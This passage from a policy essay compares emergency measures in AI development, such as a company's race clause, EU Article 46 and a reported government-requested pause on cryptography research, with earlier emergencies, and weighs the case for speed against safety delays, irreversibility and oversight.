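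| OpenAI's clause | The company | A rival's release of a risky system | The public | The company | No end stated |
| Article 46 | A national authority, or at first the police or civil protection services | A justified request | People affected by the system | The European Commission and other member states | Expiry, refusal or a completed assessment |
| Cryptography pause | The NSA | The companies' unpublished findings | Users of encryption | No known outside body | No date made public |

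Article 46 is the only one of these measures that has both outside checks and a built-in time limit. In the others, those who declare the emergency also largely control how long it lasts. This is a problem even if they act in good faith, because a company or military department that benefits from speed will tend to find the evidence for speed convincing, and an intelligence agency will tend to find reasons for secrecy.

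### The case for speed

The argument about rivals is strong when the rival is close, less careful and will not stop. In that case, a cautious developer that drops out makes nobody safer and loses its influence over how others build AI. Much safety research also requires access to the most capable models. The cryptography episode supports this view, even though it led to a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses because they were testing advanced models, and they told the government, which could then warn the public. A less responsible developer might have kept such a discovery for its own use.

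The American lead may also be small. According to one of the Reuters sources, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of research to the pause. If both figures are right, a few more months could be enough for Chinese developers to find the same weaknesses. But a race with China cannot justify every shortcut by an American company, because some of these companies compete most closely with each other, and the US government could hold them all to the same rule.

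The argument that delay leads to deaths can be put in numbers. About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month. If AI eventually prevented one death in a hundred, each month of delay would mean roughly 50,000 more deaths. That is a serious loss of life, and regulators have accepted smaller losses only reluctantly. For example, the FDA's two-month follow-up rule for COVID-19 vaccines helped to delay them while thousands of people were dying every day.

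But the same arithmetic can support waiting. If a catastrophe could kill all eight billion people, a month's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of that catastrophe by more than about one in 160,000. Many people who worry about AI would say that a month of safety work could reduce the risk by far more than that. Others would say it might not reduce the risk at all, especially if less careful developers used the month to catch up. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so the result depends mostly on people's assumptions. The same reasoning could also be used each month to justify another month's delay, indefinitely.

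A better test is whether anyone would use the time well. The FDA chose two months of follow-up because it knew roughly how soon serious reactions would appear. Anthropic's six-week delay has a stated purpose too, but outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether six weeks is enough. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is wrong, moving quickly could kill far more people than it saves.

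### Where the comparison with earlier emergencies fails

Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if at war resembles the Nuremberg defendants' plea of wartime necessity, but only in form. The defendants had deliberately harmed prisoners who could not refuse, whereas AI developers and military planners are taking risks that may never cause harm, and most of the people exposed to those risks cannot be identified. Informed consent is therefore little help as a model, because nobody can ask the whole public for consent. Protecting the public has to rely more on laws and independent review.

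The norms are also much younger. Anthropic's promise to pause was less than two and a half years old when the company withdrew it, and no law had required it. As a voluntary promise, it was closer to the working rules of researchers before 1939 than to a law, because it depended on the people it was supposed to restrain. Some governments have begun to add legal duties. Anthropic's February announcement cites laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, which require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Developers still have much freedom over what those frameworks contain.

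It is also unclear what a return to normal would mean. After an epidemic, officials can go back to the old standard of evidence for drugs, but AI models change so fast that the safeguards of 2023 might be useless against the dangers of 2027, even if every company restored them word for word. The ratchet debate is hard to apply without a stable earlier level for comparison. A better measure might be whether safeguards are keeping up with what the models can do, but Anthropic's experience suggests that even the companies find this hard to judge.

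The possibility of irreversible harm is a more important difference. In most of the earlier cases, reform came after someone exposed the damage, sometimes decades later. This was terrible for the victims, but the rest of society could still learn from what had happened. A society might not recover from an engineered pandemic or from losing control of a powerful AI system. If such dangers are real, waiting for a scandal before strengthening the rules is far too risky. People who fear that a hostile state will gain a permanent advantage also appeal to irreversibility, but they use it to argue for speed.

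Finally, AI developers help create the race they cite. Each new model puts pressure on other companies to release a better one, whereas the FDA's work on vaccines did not make the coronavirus spread faster. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks a leading company can pull others towards better practices. Many legal systems limit the defence of necessity for people who recklessly caused the danger they were trying to escape. A developer that cites the race should likewise have to show what it has done to slow it down.

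Companies are probably right when they say they cannot solve this problem alone. But if the Reuters sources are correct, three of the fiercest competitors in the industry stopped the same line of research within a few months because one government agency asked them all to. Although the request was secret and did not bind anyone in China, their compliance suggests that competition between American companies is less of an obstacle to a pause than the companies have claimed.
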